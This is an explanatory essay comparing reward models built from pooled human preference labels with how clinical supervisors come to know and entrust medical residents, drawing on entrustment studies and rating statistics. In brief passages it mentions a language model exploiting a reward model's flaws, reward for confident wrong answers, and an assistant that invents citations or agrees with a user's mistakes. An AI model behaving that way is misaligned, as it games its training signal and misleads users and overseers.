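# Can personalized reward models replace what a supervisor knows about a trainee?

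## How raters' judgments train a model, and how supervisors entrust a trainee

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. In hospitals, an experienced physician works alongside a trainee, judges the trainee's work, and decides how much the trainee may do alone. In both practices, a rater judges a learner's work. An AI developer usually collects judgments from many raters, each of whom sees a small part of that work, while the physician may have watched the same learner for months.

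### Training a model on preferences

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers start with a language model already trained to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. They then show annotators (raters paid to label data) a prompt with two answers and ask which is better. Each choice becomes a preference label, a record of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing one. Annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers can collect far more labels than written answers.

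Liu and colleagues use an example label from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Somebody asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label would be the same whether the rater knew that answer was correct, liked the fuller reply, or appreciated the warning, any of which may have been the reason.

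From many such labels developers fit a reward model, typically a language model whose output layer they replace with one that gives a single number. That number, r(x, y), is the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.8 and the Zuma answer 0.3. The sigmoid of the gap, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the Ramaphosa answer 82 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If a rater's label agrees with this prediction, the loss, or penalty, is −ln(0.82), about 0.20. If the label disagrees, the loss is 1.70 and training pushes the two scores closer together. Because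 the prediction depends only on the gap, scores of 11.8 and 10.3 would predict the same choices, and so, as Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can never determine a score's absolute level. A reward model can therefore rank two bad answers without any sign that both are bad.

In the last stage, the reward model scores the language model's answers in place of the raters, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a language model trained hard against an imperfect reward model may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of improving. Some of those flaws come from the raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that fits such labels well will also reward confidence.

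### What pooling discards

Developers usually pool the labels. When several annotators have judged the same pair of responses, developers commonly take the majority vote as its label. When each pair has a single annotator, they put everyone's labels into one dataset and fit one reward model to all of them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that such a model treats the probability that one response beats the other as the average of the individual raters' probabilities, and ignores how far the individuals lie from that average.

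Barreto and colleagues give the example of a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. If 100 raters judge the two answers, a majority vote reduces their judgments to one label, "first beats second", which is the same label that a vote of 100 to 0 would produce. Keeping all 100 labels is better because it preserves the split. The best-fitting score gap is then ln(51/49), about 0.04, and sigmoid(0.04) corresponds to a 0.51 probability that a rater prefers the first answer. But the first answer still scores higher, so a system that drafts both answers and returns the higher-scoring one will return the first every time, even to the 49 who preferred the second. Barreto and colleagues point out that if the system instead alternates between the answers in proportion to the votes, everybody is unhappy about half the time.

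The figure of 0.51 could also have come from very different groups. In one group, 51 raters would always choose the first answer and 49 never would. In another, all 100 are close to indifferent and each picks the first answer with probability 0.51. Barreto and colleagues describe a game that shows the difference. A player must choose an answer before learning which rater will judge it, and wins if the rater approves. The best the player can do is 51% with either group. If the player sees who the rater is before choosing, they win every time with the divided group but still only 51% of the time with the indifferent one. Knowing the rater can therefore help a great deal or not at all, and the pooled figure doesn't show which. Training on the proportion itself, a "soft" label of 0.51, does not distinguish the groups either, since the standard Bradley–Terry fit captures only the mean preference,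 according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026).

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the method's unstated assumptions that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. If disagreement were mostly carelessness, pooling would average out the mistakes and none of this would matter much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested the assumption on two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples they read, most conflicts came from length, format, level of difficulty or an ambiguous prompt, matters on which sensible people differ. Standard reward models trained on the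 data favored one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when the training included every annotator's label.

Errors in an answer, including invented facts, played a part in a smaller share of the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues classified (14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2), but these conflicts bear more directly on reliability. Errors can be hard to spot, and people weigh them differently. The minority on such a pair may be the annotators who noticed the mistake. A majority vote drops their judgments, and if the dataset does not identify its annotators, nobody can later check whether the same few people tend to notice errors.

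Preference datasets often do not identify their annotators. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets that could show whether the choice of annotators changes the result, and found few. HelpSteer2 as distributed gives combined scores with no annotator identity (Zhang and colleagues had to release the individual annotations separately, with help from the dataset's creators), and in PRISM no two people rate the same item. MultiPref does separate ordinary crowdworkers from screened experts. Jha found that the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs on which each group agreed internally. The experts were not necessarily right, since across the whole dataset the two experts on an item disagreed half the time. Still, both groups' judgments ranked six AI models in the same order, because the reversals largely cancelled out. A reward model, however, trains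 on individual pairs, where the reversals do not cancel out. Jha expects the divergence to carry over into reward models but did not test it.

### Entrusting a trainee

After medical school, doctors spend several years as residents, treating patients under the supervision of senior physicians. In the United States, the senior physician responsible for a patient is called the attending. An attending who lets a resident act alone relies on the resident to do the task correctly and to ask for help when that is no longer likely. Entrustment is the decision to let a trainee do a task with a stated degree of supervision.

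The task is usually an entrustable professional activity (EPA). Medical educators introduced EPAs in 2005, after long lists of competencies had proved hard to connect with daily work. ten Cate and Hennus (2024), in *Entrustable professional activities and entrustment decision-making for competency-based education*, describe competencies as qualities of a person and EPAs as units of work. For example, managing a patient who arrives with a common acute illness is an EPA that draws on good communication and many other competencies. The American Board of Surgery's *EPAs for General Surgery* lists 18 EPAs, which US residency programs have used since July 2023. The board had collected over 525,000 assessments by October 2025, according to its *SAGES 2025 ABS Update* (2025).

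For each EPA, a supervisor or committee states how much supervision the trainee needs. On the best-known scale, a trainee at the first level may only observe. At the second, the trainee does the work with a supervisor in the room, and at the third, with one who can arrive within minutes. At the fourth, the trainee works with no supervisor close at hand and reports afterwards. At the fifth, the trainee may supervise others. Programs vary these steps considerably. *Entrustable professional activities in medical education* (Fernandes, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 478 studies and found this scale in 69 and other multilevel scales in 131. The US accreditation rules, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), use three broader levels: direct supervision, in which the supervising physician is present or watching by video link; indirect supervision, in which the physician is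 not watching but is immediately available; and oversight, in which the physician reviews the care afterwards. First-year residents must begin under direct supervision, and every program must specify when a resident has to contact the supervising physician.

Supervisors make many of these decisions on the spot. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a senior student about to take a history from a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The physician must decide whether to sit in or just hear the student's summary afterwards. The decision may well change if the patient is a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain. Each decision covers one task at one moment and sets no precedent. It depends on the student, the patient's risk and how busy the clinic is.

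A formal decision, which the medical literature calls summative, holds from then on. In *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, van Enk and ten Cate (2020) say that a committee makes it, ideally of people who have worked with the resident, using evidence gathered from several sources over time. They also show that the two kinds of decision are recorded differently. After an on-the-spot decision, a supervisor may fill in a retrospective form such as the Ottawa scale, which runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". A formal decision uses a prospective scale and carries more risk, because the committee gives up oversight of cases that nobody has seen yet. When they wrote, formal assessment in North America included only on-the-spot decisions. That has since changed in surgery, where the American Board of Surgery now asks program committees to record summative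 decisions for each resident, using the short assessments of the previous six months.

These forms also lose information. A rating of "I had to do" may mean that the resident lacked skill or that the operating room was running late. Van Enk and ten Cate argue that assessors learn far more about a trainee than they are able, or sometimes willing, to write down, and a committee allowed to consult only the written file has to decide without that knowledge. A preference label contains even less information than a bare entrustment form, which at least names the trainee and the task.

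### An attending who knows her resident

For example, an attending may have supervised one resident for four months and found that his examinations are thorough and his diagnoses are usually right, but that he under-reports doubt. When he is torn between two diagnoses, he presents one of them in the same even tone he uses when he is sure. The attending knows this because more than once she has found in the chart a test for a second possibility he never mentioned to her. So she lets him admit patients with pneumonia while she is elsewhere in the building, but when he calls about chest pain, she asks what else he has considered before she decides whether to come.

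In *How do residents respond to uncertainty with peers and supervisors*, Blissett, Skinner and colleagues (2024) put 14 residents through simulated emergencies involving pregnant patients with heart disease and interviewed them afterwards. The residents readily told other residents when they did not know something, but they were reluctant to tell supervisors, mainly for fear of seeming less trustworthy or less independent. Supervisors can notice when a trainee leaves out problems. In *Insight in the development of the mutual trust relationship*, Bonnie, Visser and colleagues (2020) held focus groups with Dutch general practitioners. One trainer who took part had become wary when a trainee told only success stories while patients or the practice assistant reported otherwise.

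Now suppose the hospital collected preference labels instead. Ten physicians, including the attending, compare two notes on the same patient. The resident's note gives a single firm diagnosis, while his colleague's lists two possible diagnoses and what would decide between them. The nine physicians who know neither author choose the resident's note, but the attending chooses his colleague's. A majority vote discards her choice, and a pooled reward model treats it as one dissenting label in ten.

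The obvious fix is to record who made each judgment. Barreto and colleagues would add only an anonymous rater number to each record of a prompt, two answers and a choice. With enough of the attending's choices, a personalized reward model, whose scores depend on the rater, could learn that she favors notes that state alternatives. Other proposals estimate how reliable each rater is, train on a user's reactions over time, or give an assistant a stored memory of the user. All of these approaches keep information about the rater that pooling judgments discards.

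The attending, however, knows how likely this resident is to be right about the next patient with chest pain, and whether he will call her if he is unsure. She doesn't object to firm notes in general, and the same note from a trainee who always voices his doubts would reassure her. Even with the rater number added, the record doesn't include who wrote the answers or whether the diagnosis turned out to be right. Whether a rater's identity, or a long history of that rater's judgments, can nonetheless recover what she knows about the resident is an open question.

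## What a clinical supervisor learns about a trainee over time

Researchers have mostly studied what clinical supervisors expect of trainees by asking them to explain why they let one trainee act alone and stayed close to another. Their answers include evidence about the trainee, but also many other considerations.

### What moves a decision to entrust

Research on entrustment sorts the influences on a supervisor's decision to trust a trainee with a task into five groups: the trainee, the supervisor, their relationship, the task and the context. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* fits these into a model from organizational psychology. The relevant qualities in the trainee are ability, good intentions and integrity. The supervisor's decision also depends on past experience with trainees and a general readiness to trust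 people, which in this model is something like a personality trait. The relationship matters largely through its length and intensity, because a supervisor who has seen little of a trainee must rely on credentials or a first impression. Tasks vary in complexity and urgency, and contexts vary in factors such as the time of day and whether anyone else can help.

Several of these factors can change the decision even when the trainee hasn't changed. A supervisor may give an urgent job to a beginner because nobody else is around, or hold back an experienced resident after earlier decisions to trust turned out badly. The model therefore separates trust, a willingness to take a risk on somebody, from the supervision the trainee gets.

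In *How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks*, Choo, Arora and colleagues (2014) analyzed interviews with 90 residents and attendings at the University of Chicago and counted 535 mentions of factors affecting trust. Of these, 170 concerned the trainee's character or clinical ability, 146 the task, 120 the supervisor and 99 the hospital system. The last figure includes 61 mentions of the trainee's year of training or previous experience, but even with those added to the trainee's total, the trainee accounts for less than half. Counting mentions is a crude way to weigh influences. Still, a score for the resident based on the level of supervision would also reflect many other things.

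*The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (ten Cate and Chen, 2020) reviewed 13 publications from ten studies and identified five qualities that supervisors look for in a trainee. Capability means being able to do the particular task in varied circumstances and in reasonable time. Integrity includes being truthful and putting the patient first. Reliability means working conscientiously, consistently and predictably. Trainees show humility when they recognize their limits, ask for help and learn from correction. They show agency when they act without waiting for a prompt, for instance by anticipating a problem.

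"Reliability" in this list is narrower than learner reliability, which is how likely a learner is to do a given kind of task correctly, or to ask for help when it cannot. Learner reliability depends at least as much on capability and humility as on the kind of reliability listed here. Ten Cate and Chen also chose studies they considered influential instead of searching the literature systematically. Those studies record which qualities supervisors value, but not whether supervisors judge them correctly.

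### What the supervisor comes to know, and how

To decide about the next patient with chest pain, the attending needs more specific knowledge of the trainee than summaries like humility and integrity. This knowledge comes in roughly five kinds, which depend on different observations.

The most basic thing an attending learns about a resident is how often he gets each kind of task wrong. She can see errors of technique as they happen when she watches him examine a patient or insert a line. Errors of judgment usually emerge later, when a scan contradicts his diagnosis or a patient he sent home comes back, and she learns of them only if she follows the patient or reads the chart. She also needs a separate error rate for each task, which leaves her with fewer observations for each. Ten chest-pain cases without a mistake are weak evidence, because a resident who errs in a quarter of such cases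 would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). To rule out an error rate above 3% with similar confidence, she would need about 100 cases without a mistake, and she may not see that many in four months.

The attending also learns whether the resident asks for help in time. She sees the calls he makes, and attendings give weight to them. One told the Chicago interviewer that "if you're not calling to check in, then I don't trust your judgment". But a resident who doesn't call may not have needed help, so she has to find the cases in which he did need it and didn't call. Some turn up in the chart the next morning, others as near misses, which are errors that somebody caught before they harmed the patient. In several of the studies that ten Cate and Chen reviewed, supervisors also wanted trainees to call before they got into trouble.

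A supervisor can check the honesty of a trainee's reports only against a second source for the same facts. Some attendings in a study by Choo and colleagues looked up laboratory results before the morning round and waited to see whether the resident would mention them. If a patient's hemoglobin had dropped sharply and the resident didn't mention it, the attending brought it up and became more involved in the case. The attending can't tell from one omission whether the resident concealed the result or never looked it up, but may be able to tell from repeated omissions and the resident's explanations for them. Another attending complained that residents can spin what they know, and that it is hard to unravel "unless you treat them like a hostile witness on the stand".

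To learn how a trainee responds to correction, a supervisor has to see him face the same kind of problem at least twice, with a correction in between, and remember the first attempt when she watches the second. She also has to keep track of the order of her observations to see a trend. A resident who missed four diagnoses in his first month and none in his fourth may have the same total as one who missed none in his first month and four in his fourth, but only the one who is improving has earned more independence.

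Supervisors who lack such observations use substitutes, including reputation, year of training and manner. Confidence, or too much of it, came up more often in the Chicago interviews than any other personal characteristic. Some attendings used it to gauge ability, while others treated overconfidence as a warning. Confidence can also lead annotators to reward a wrong answer, and a resident who under-reports his doubts would rate well on it.

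### Trust in short and long placements

*Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* distinguishes trust based on credentials alone (presumptive trust), on a first impression (initial trust), and on extended contact (grounded trust). The Chicago attendings, interviewed at the end of a hospital ward rotation, relied heavily on first impressions. Many described an early test, often the resident's first night on call and the day after, and used the result to decide how closely to supervise for the rest of the rotation. One wanted to know above all whether the resident could tell which patients were sick.

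Al-Sulaiman, Heeneman and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training*, interviewed 20 supervisors in Saudi Arabia who had less than five years' supervisory experience and supervised each trainee for three months. They generally supervised new trainees closely at first, whatever the trainees' credentials. They described a "gray zone" in which their view of a trainee shifted back and forth with what they saw. A single surprise could reduce their trust, as when a fourth-year resident asked a question the supervisor would have expected from a second-year. Short rotations and heavy workloads often interrupted this process and sometimes led to superficial or "fake" entrustment.

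Penner, Hauer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 preceptors, or supervising physicians, at two San Francisco clinics for *How preceptors develop trust in continuity clinic residents*. Residents there attend about 150 half-day sessions over three years, and a preceptor follows the same resident for at least one of those years. Repeated contact let preceptors see patterns in how a resident prepared, reasoned and followed through, and whether the resident acted on feedback. Preceptors who knew a patient well could tell at once when the resident had missed something. Such contact can build trust. A student quoted in *Becoming more integrated into the community*, a study of a long clerkship, said the preceptor "could trust me with things that I had clearly demonstrated beforehand".

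Yet the San Francisco preceptors rarely checked the orders a resident placed after a visit or heard how the patient fared. Patients might take months to complete their tests, and by then the resident might be working with someone else. Preceptors often relied on the resident's own presentation to learn about a patient, and one pointed out that a resident who presents really well may be "glossing over things". So they tended to assume that the resident had carried out the agreed plan.

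So over years of contact, these preceptors heard many more presentations but did not see many more verified outcomes, meaning checks of whether the work was right that do not depend on how the rater felt about it. A supervisor could learn more about a resident's error rate from a month of regular chart checks than from a year of listening to him present.

### Leniency and bias

A supervisor who has seen plenty may still rate a trainee inaccurately. Gin, ten Cate and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses*, assembled 24,187 records of observed tasks from 552 students at one US medical school. On a four-level scale, 57% of the ratings were at the top level and 0.5% at the bottom. Students filled in 85% of the records, so supervisors' leniency can't fully explain the high ratings. The average student had 44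 records and the average supervisor had five, so most of a student's records came from supervisors who knew them only briefly.

Leniency is clearer at the end of residency. US programs rate every resident twice a year on the Milestones, scales that describe progress in areas such as medical knowledge, communication and professionalism. Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025) compared these ratings with later performance in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*. They used ratings from six months before graduation because the final ones vary less and are more prone to leniency. They suggest that program directors may mistake level 4, a recommended goal, for a graduation requirement. Written comments have a similar problem. Gin and colleagues cite research in which supervisors wrote less directly than they might have, under pressure to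 preserve the working relationship.

Evidence on gender bias is mixed. Gin and colleagues review a study in emergency medicine that found men attained milestones at a higher rate during residency, and one in surgery that found no gender bias in faculty entrustment ratings, although female residents rated themselves lower. Neither study establishes whether knowing a trainee for a long time weakens a supervisor's prejudice or strengthens it.

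### Passing the knowledge on

If the attending could write down what she knows about the resident, the resident's next supervisor could start from there. Medical educators call sharing this information "learner handover", and several experiments have tested whether it distorts the next supervisor's ratings.

Shaw, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *How Biased Are You*, showed 42 faculty members and senior residents six videos of simulated patient encounters. The acted performances were all average, but some raters first read a positive handover about the learner, some read a negative one, and some read nothing. On a nine-point scale, the mean score was 5.97 after a positive handover and 5.29 after a negative one, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Neither group's scores differed significantly from those of the raters who had read nothing, according to KeyLIME Podcast's *Of course I am not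 biased!*. Most of those who received a handover guessed the experiment's purpose, and half believed the handover had not influenced them.

A single word about a learner can affect the score they receive. *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn* (2023) reports an experiment in which people at a medical education conference watched a video of a learner after hearing that the learner was either "above-average" or "below-average". The mean score was 15.1 out of 30 among those who heard "above-average" and 12.5 among those who heard "below-average".

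Humphrey-Murto, D'Aoust and colleagues (2025) then tried something closer to a real placement in *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters*. They had 57 raters watch the same resident in five videos. The handover had no significant overall effect. If anything, raters who had read the negative report trusted the resident more, with a mean of 3.62 out of 5 against 3.42 after the positive one. But with 19 raters in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest bias, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed close to 200. The resident's first performance also seemed stronger than they had intended, which may have masked an effect of the handover. They cite an older experiment with psychology students in which prior information swayed the first rating, and later ratings moved toward what the person being rated actually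 did.

A previous supervisor's verdict can evidently influence a rating when the new rater has little other evidence. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the rating. In these experiments the reports were fictional, so any shift toward them was an error. A new supervisor who becomes more careful because a colleague saw the resident miss several heart attacks is using evidence sensibly. But her rating would no longer be an independent record of what she saw, and a later reader who counted both supervisors' opinions would count the colleague's twice.

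The effect of a handover may also depend on how specific it is. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which the handover report named a minor weakness in communication or medical expertise. Ratings did not shift, but feedback to the learner became better targeted.

### What a competency committee keeps and loses

Residency programs also pool judgments, through a clinical competency committee of faculty members who review what supervisors have recorded about each resident and agree on ratings such as the Milestones. Because the committee combines many raters' views of one trainee, a single attending's harshness counts for less, and a weakness that several people noticed separately stands out. Unlike a pool of preference labels, the committee's file also shows which trainee each judgment is about, and often which task.

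Supervisors value this kind of pooling. In Dutch obstetrics and gynecology, programs formally entrust residents with 74 separate activities. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018) asked directors of these programs to pick the three most important factors in letting a resident work independently. Of the 54 who replied, 44 chose their colleagues' experience with the resident and 30 chose their own. But 32 of the directors did not think that being entrusted with every activity made a resident a competent gynecologist. Some said that the entrustment decisions neglected communication and collaboration.

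In interviews for the same study, 12 faculty members described what formal decisions leave out. A formal decision felt fixed to them, but they could give informal trust one night and withdraw it the next. One said that some residents were entrusted "according to the papers" although nobody on the faculty would leave them in full charge of a patient. In the attending's case, the file might list her resident at level 3 for admitting patients but would probably have no place for the exception she makes for chest pain.

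Formal requirements can also become an exercise in counting. *Beyond the Numbers* (Al-Diery, Marotti and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 pharmacy interns in Australia who had to collect at least ten observations at level 3 for each core activity that applied to them. Level 3 means working independently, with help on request. Some interns feared a "numbers game" in which feedback tailed off once they reached that level. Some also found that supervisors had entrusted them before they felt ready for more complex work.

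### Whether ratings predict what happens to patients

The largest test of these pooled ratings is discouraging. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) linked the end-of-residency ratings of 6,898 new hospital physicians to 455,120 hospital stays of older patients. Patients of physicians with high overall ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7% higher than patients of those with low ratings, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the ratings predicted none of the other outcomes. By contrast, patients of physicians who scored in the top quarter on the certification examination had a seven-day death rate 8.0% lower than patients of those in the bottom quarter, and were less likely to return to the hospital within a week.

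In surgery the findings are mixed. Chen and colleagues summarize a study of general surgeons in which composite Milestones ratings were unrelated to deaths or complications, and another in which machine learning found predictive patterns among individual ratings. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* reports that vascular surgeons' ratings were associated with complications after a common operation, and that the risk varied with how far a surgeon's rating was from their program's average. This would make sense if some programs rate more generously than others.

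Ratings are better at predicting how patients feel about their doctor. Chen and colleagues matched 1,349 physicians to 87,885 patient surveys from the physicians' first year of practice. Physicians with higher communication ratings received the best possible overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for those with lower ratings. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, a study of 9,340 physicians, those with the lowest ratings for professionalism and communication received more complaints. Faculty ratings probably capture a trainee's manner better than diagnostic accuracy because faculty see that manner every day but often never learn whether a diagnosis was right.

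Patient deaths are an imprecise measure of an individual doctor. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality* attributes only 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying to differences between physicians, and 12% to differences between hospitals. But noise alone cannot explain what Gray's team found, because exam scores did predict deaths among the same patients. The scores therefore reflected something related to patient survival that the ratings missed.

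These studies tested the ratings that programs reported, which leniency and committee discussion had already affected, and not what one attending privately expected of one resident with one kind of patient. Her expectations are hard to check because she acts on them. If she doubts that he can manage chest pain, she comes to the bedside and corrects the plan, the patient does well, and the outcome shows no error by the resident. To find out whether her doubt was justified, somebody would have to record what she expected before the case and what he proposed before she stepped in.

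## Separating the rater, the learner and the relationship in a judgment

When the attending gives her resident a 3 out of 5 for a chest-pain case, the score depends on how strictly she rates, how good he is, how hard the case was and what she has come to think of him in particular. Statisticians have two established frameworks for separating these influences. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variation in scores among its sources, such as the people rated, the raters and the tasks. The social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny developed with Larry La Voie in the late 1970s, does something similar for people's judgments of one another.

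### The parts of a rating

Put together, the two frameworks give a formula for a single rating:

rating = mean + rater + learner + relationship + task + learner-by-task + noise

The mean is the average of all the ratings, and every other term is a deviation from it. A strict rater has a negative rater term, and a learner whom everybody rates highly has a positive learner term. The relationship term is the part of a judgment specific to one rater and one learner. In Kenny's (2021) example of Mary and her little lamb, it is how much Mary likes this lamb beyond her liking for lambs in general and the lamb's popularity with everyone else. The task term reflects how hard the task is for everybody, while the learner-by-task term reflects one learner's strength or weakness on a particular task, such as the resident's trouble with chest pain. Noise is whatever remains, including the effect of the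 particular patient and mistakes in filling out the form.

Suppose two supervisors each rate the same two residents once.

| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 4 | 3 |
| Supervisor B | 3 | 4 |

The mean score is 3.5. Each supervisor's average is also 3.5, so neither is stricter than the other, and each resident's average is 3.5, so neither is better. The rater and learner effects are all zero, yet every score is half a point from the mean. Supervisor A may have seen something in Resident 1 that Supervisor B missed, or all four differences may be noise. We can't tell which from these scores, because with one rating per pair the relationship effect is mixed up with random error (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025, *Interrater Reliability for Interdependent Social Network Data*). Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* recommends measuring the same thing twice, either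 in two ways or at two times, and counting only the part that correlates across the measurements as the relationship effect.

The supervisors rate both residents again on new cases, because a supervisor who rereads the same note will probably just repeat her opinion of it. If the new ratings produce the same table, the half-points may be lasting, and if they produce the reverse, the half-points average to zero. One repeat is weak evidence, since noise alone would lean the same way as before about half the time, but five repeats would all lean that way by chance only once in 32.

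Repeating the ratings doesn't help if the supervisors see different kinds of work. If Supervisor A sees both residents only on the ward and Supervisor B sees them only in the clinic, the table could mean that Resident 1 is better on the ward and Resident 2 is better in the clinic. This learner-by-task effect would look exactly like a relationship effect, even after many repeats. Kenny also notes that the model is unusable when each person belongs to only one pair. Data from AI users can have a related gap. If every user rates only the same assistant, a user's low scores may come from strictness or from bad experiences with that assistant, and the rater and relationship terms can't be separated.

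### How large the relationship term is

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, had enough repeated ratings to estimate most of these parts. They analyzed 45,526 ratings that 448 faculty members in Taiwan gave to 466 ear, nose and throat residents, on a five-level supervision scale. The typical resident had 87 ratings from nine faculty members, or about ten from each. The variation in the ratings divided as follows:

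| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Resident | 26.9% |
| Faculty rater | 10.8% |
| Resident and rater together | 10.4% |
| Activity | 4.2% |
| Rater and activity together | 3.1% |
| Workplace setting | 2.5% |
| Resident and activity together | 2.0% |
| Everything else | 40.1% |

The relationship term is about as large as the differences in strictness between raters, but it may include more than the rater's opinion of the resident. The analysis has no term for time, so a faculty member who rated a resident mainly in the first year of training would seem to have an unusually low view of that resident. The resident's own share reflects seniority as well as competence, since the program expects level 2 on every activity in the first year and level 5 on nearly all of them in the last.

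A resident could have a weakness confined to one kind of case, which is the attending's main worry, even though the learner-by-task share is only 2%. Such a weakness would hardly show in these ratings because the activities are broad ("assessing and managing patients with vertigo" is one) and raters may let their general impression of a resident decide the level for all of them. The largest share, 40.1%, covers everything specific to the occasion. It could not be divided further because no two faculty members rated the same encounter, and adjusting for whether the case was routine or advanced reduced it only to 39.1%.

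Generalizability theory counts the relationship term as error when the aim is to rank residents, because one rater's particular view does not carry over to other raters. Its coefficient, which would equal 1 if there were no error, is calculated by dividing each error term by the number of raters, activities or ratings over which it is averaged. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues project a coefficient of 0.77 for ten ratings from three faculty members across three activities. By the same formula, unlimited ratings from one supervisor across every kind of task could not raise the coefficient above 0.72, which is 26.9 / (26.9 + 10.4). The usual advice is therefore to add raters. That makes sense if the supervisor's particular view of a resident is a quirk, but it dilutes her view just as much if she is the best-informed person in the hospital, and the variance shares are the same in both cases.

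Psychologists have found large relationship terms in everyday judgments too. Summarizing this research, Kenny (2021) attributes 42% of the variance in ratings of personality traits, and 57% in liking, to the rater's unique view of the person. But these views change over time. When people met for an hour on four successive days, the relationship effect on one day correlated 0.76 with that on the next, compared with 0.98 for the effect of the person being rated. Over nearly six months, among people who already knew each other fairly well, the correlation for the relationship effect was only 0.28. A rater's unique impression of someone's traits also correlates at about 0.65 with their unique liking for that person, and nobody knows which causes which. None of these studies concerned clinical work, where a supervisor may have firmer grounds for her view. Still, a large relationship term is not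 in itself evidence of knowledge, because it could reflect affection.

### Two senses of "relationship-specific"

Even when a supervisor's unique view of a learner is well founded, it may be specific to their relationship in either of two senses. She may have used the relationship to learn something that is true of the learner everywhere, or she may have learned how the learner behaves with her.

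The attending spent months checking charts before she discovered that her resident under-reports doubt. If he does this with every supervisor, it is a fact about him, and it matters just as much on a night shift with someone he has never met. It appears in the relationship term only because no other rater knows it. If every supervisor in the hospital checked the same charts, they would all rate him lower, and the effect would appear in the learner term instead.

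Suppose instead that he hides his doubts only from her, because she once scolded him for hesitating. This is a fact about their relationship. It should change how she supervises him (and perhaps how she reacts to hesitation), but it would mislead his next supervisor. Something like this probably happens in hospitals, since the residents Blissett and colleagues interviewed told each other things they kept from supervisors.

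An outside observer can help tell the two apart. Ten Hove and colleagues extended the social relations model to studies in which raters watch people interact without taking part. They illustrate the method with data from a mimicry study that Kenny also describes. Strangers held five-minute conversations in pairs, and three trained observers rated how much each person mimicked the other. Particular pairings accounted for 55% of the variance. Because the observers were not in the conversations, this was a difference in how people behaved with different partners, not just in what the partners thought of them. A hospital could likewise have an observer follow the resident through shifts with several attendings and count the doubts he left out of his reports.

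Users of AI systems also learn things in both senses. A user who catches an assistant inventing citations has probably learned something that matters to everyone who uses the same model, but a user whose assistant has started to agree with their mistakes may have learned only how it behaves with them. A stand-in for the attending most needs the first kind of knowledge, because that kind can guide people who have no history with the learner.

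### What a comparison cancels

All of this concerns ratings, in which a rater scores one piece of work. AI developers mostly collect comparisons, which remove several of the terms.

Examiners in Britain have made use of this property. Several boards there set examinations in the same subject, and somebody has to check that their grades are equivalent. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, describes how senior examiners do this by reading two candidates' scripts and choosing the better one. In the older method, examiners decided whether each script was above or below the standard, which worked only if they all had the same standard in mind. A severe examiner comparing two scripts thinks less of both by the same amount, so her severity doesn't affect her choice. David Andrich showed this mathematically in 1978, and Bramley lists it first among the method's advantages.

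In an examination study, the two scripts come from different candidates, so the subtraction keeps the difference in ability between them. But if one model wrote both answers in a preference label, the subtraction removes the learner's ability as well as the rater's severity.

To see this, write out rater i's score for answer y, which learner j gave to prompt x:

score of y = mean + rater(i) + learner(j) + relationship(i, j) + task(x) + learner-by-task(j, x) + v(i, x, y)

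The last term, v, is how much better or worse rater i finds this particular answer than the other terms would predict. In the formula for a rating it was part of the noise. For a second answer y′ from the same learner to the same prompt, the first six terms are identical and only v changes. The difference between the scores is therefore

score of y − score of y′ = v(i, x, y) − v(i, x, y′)

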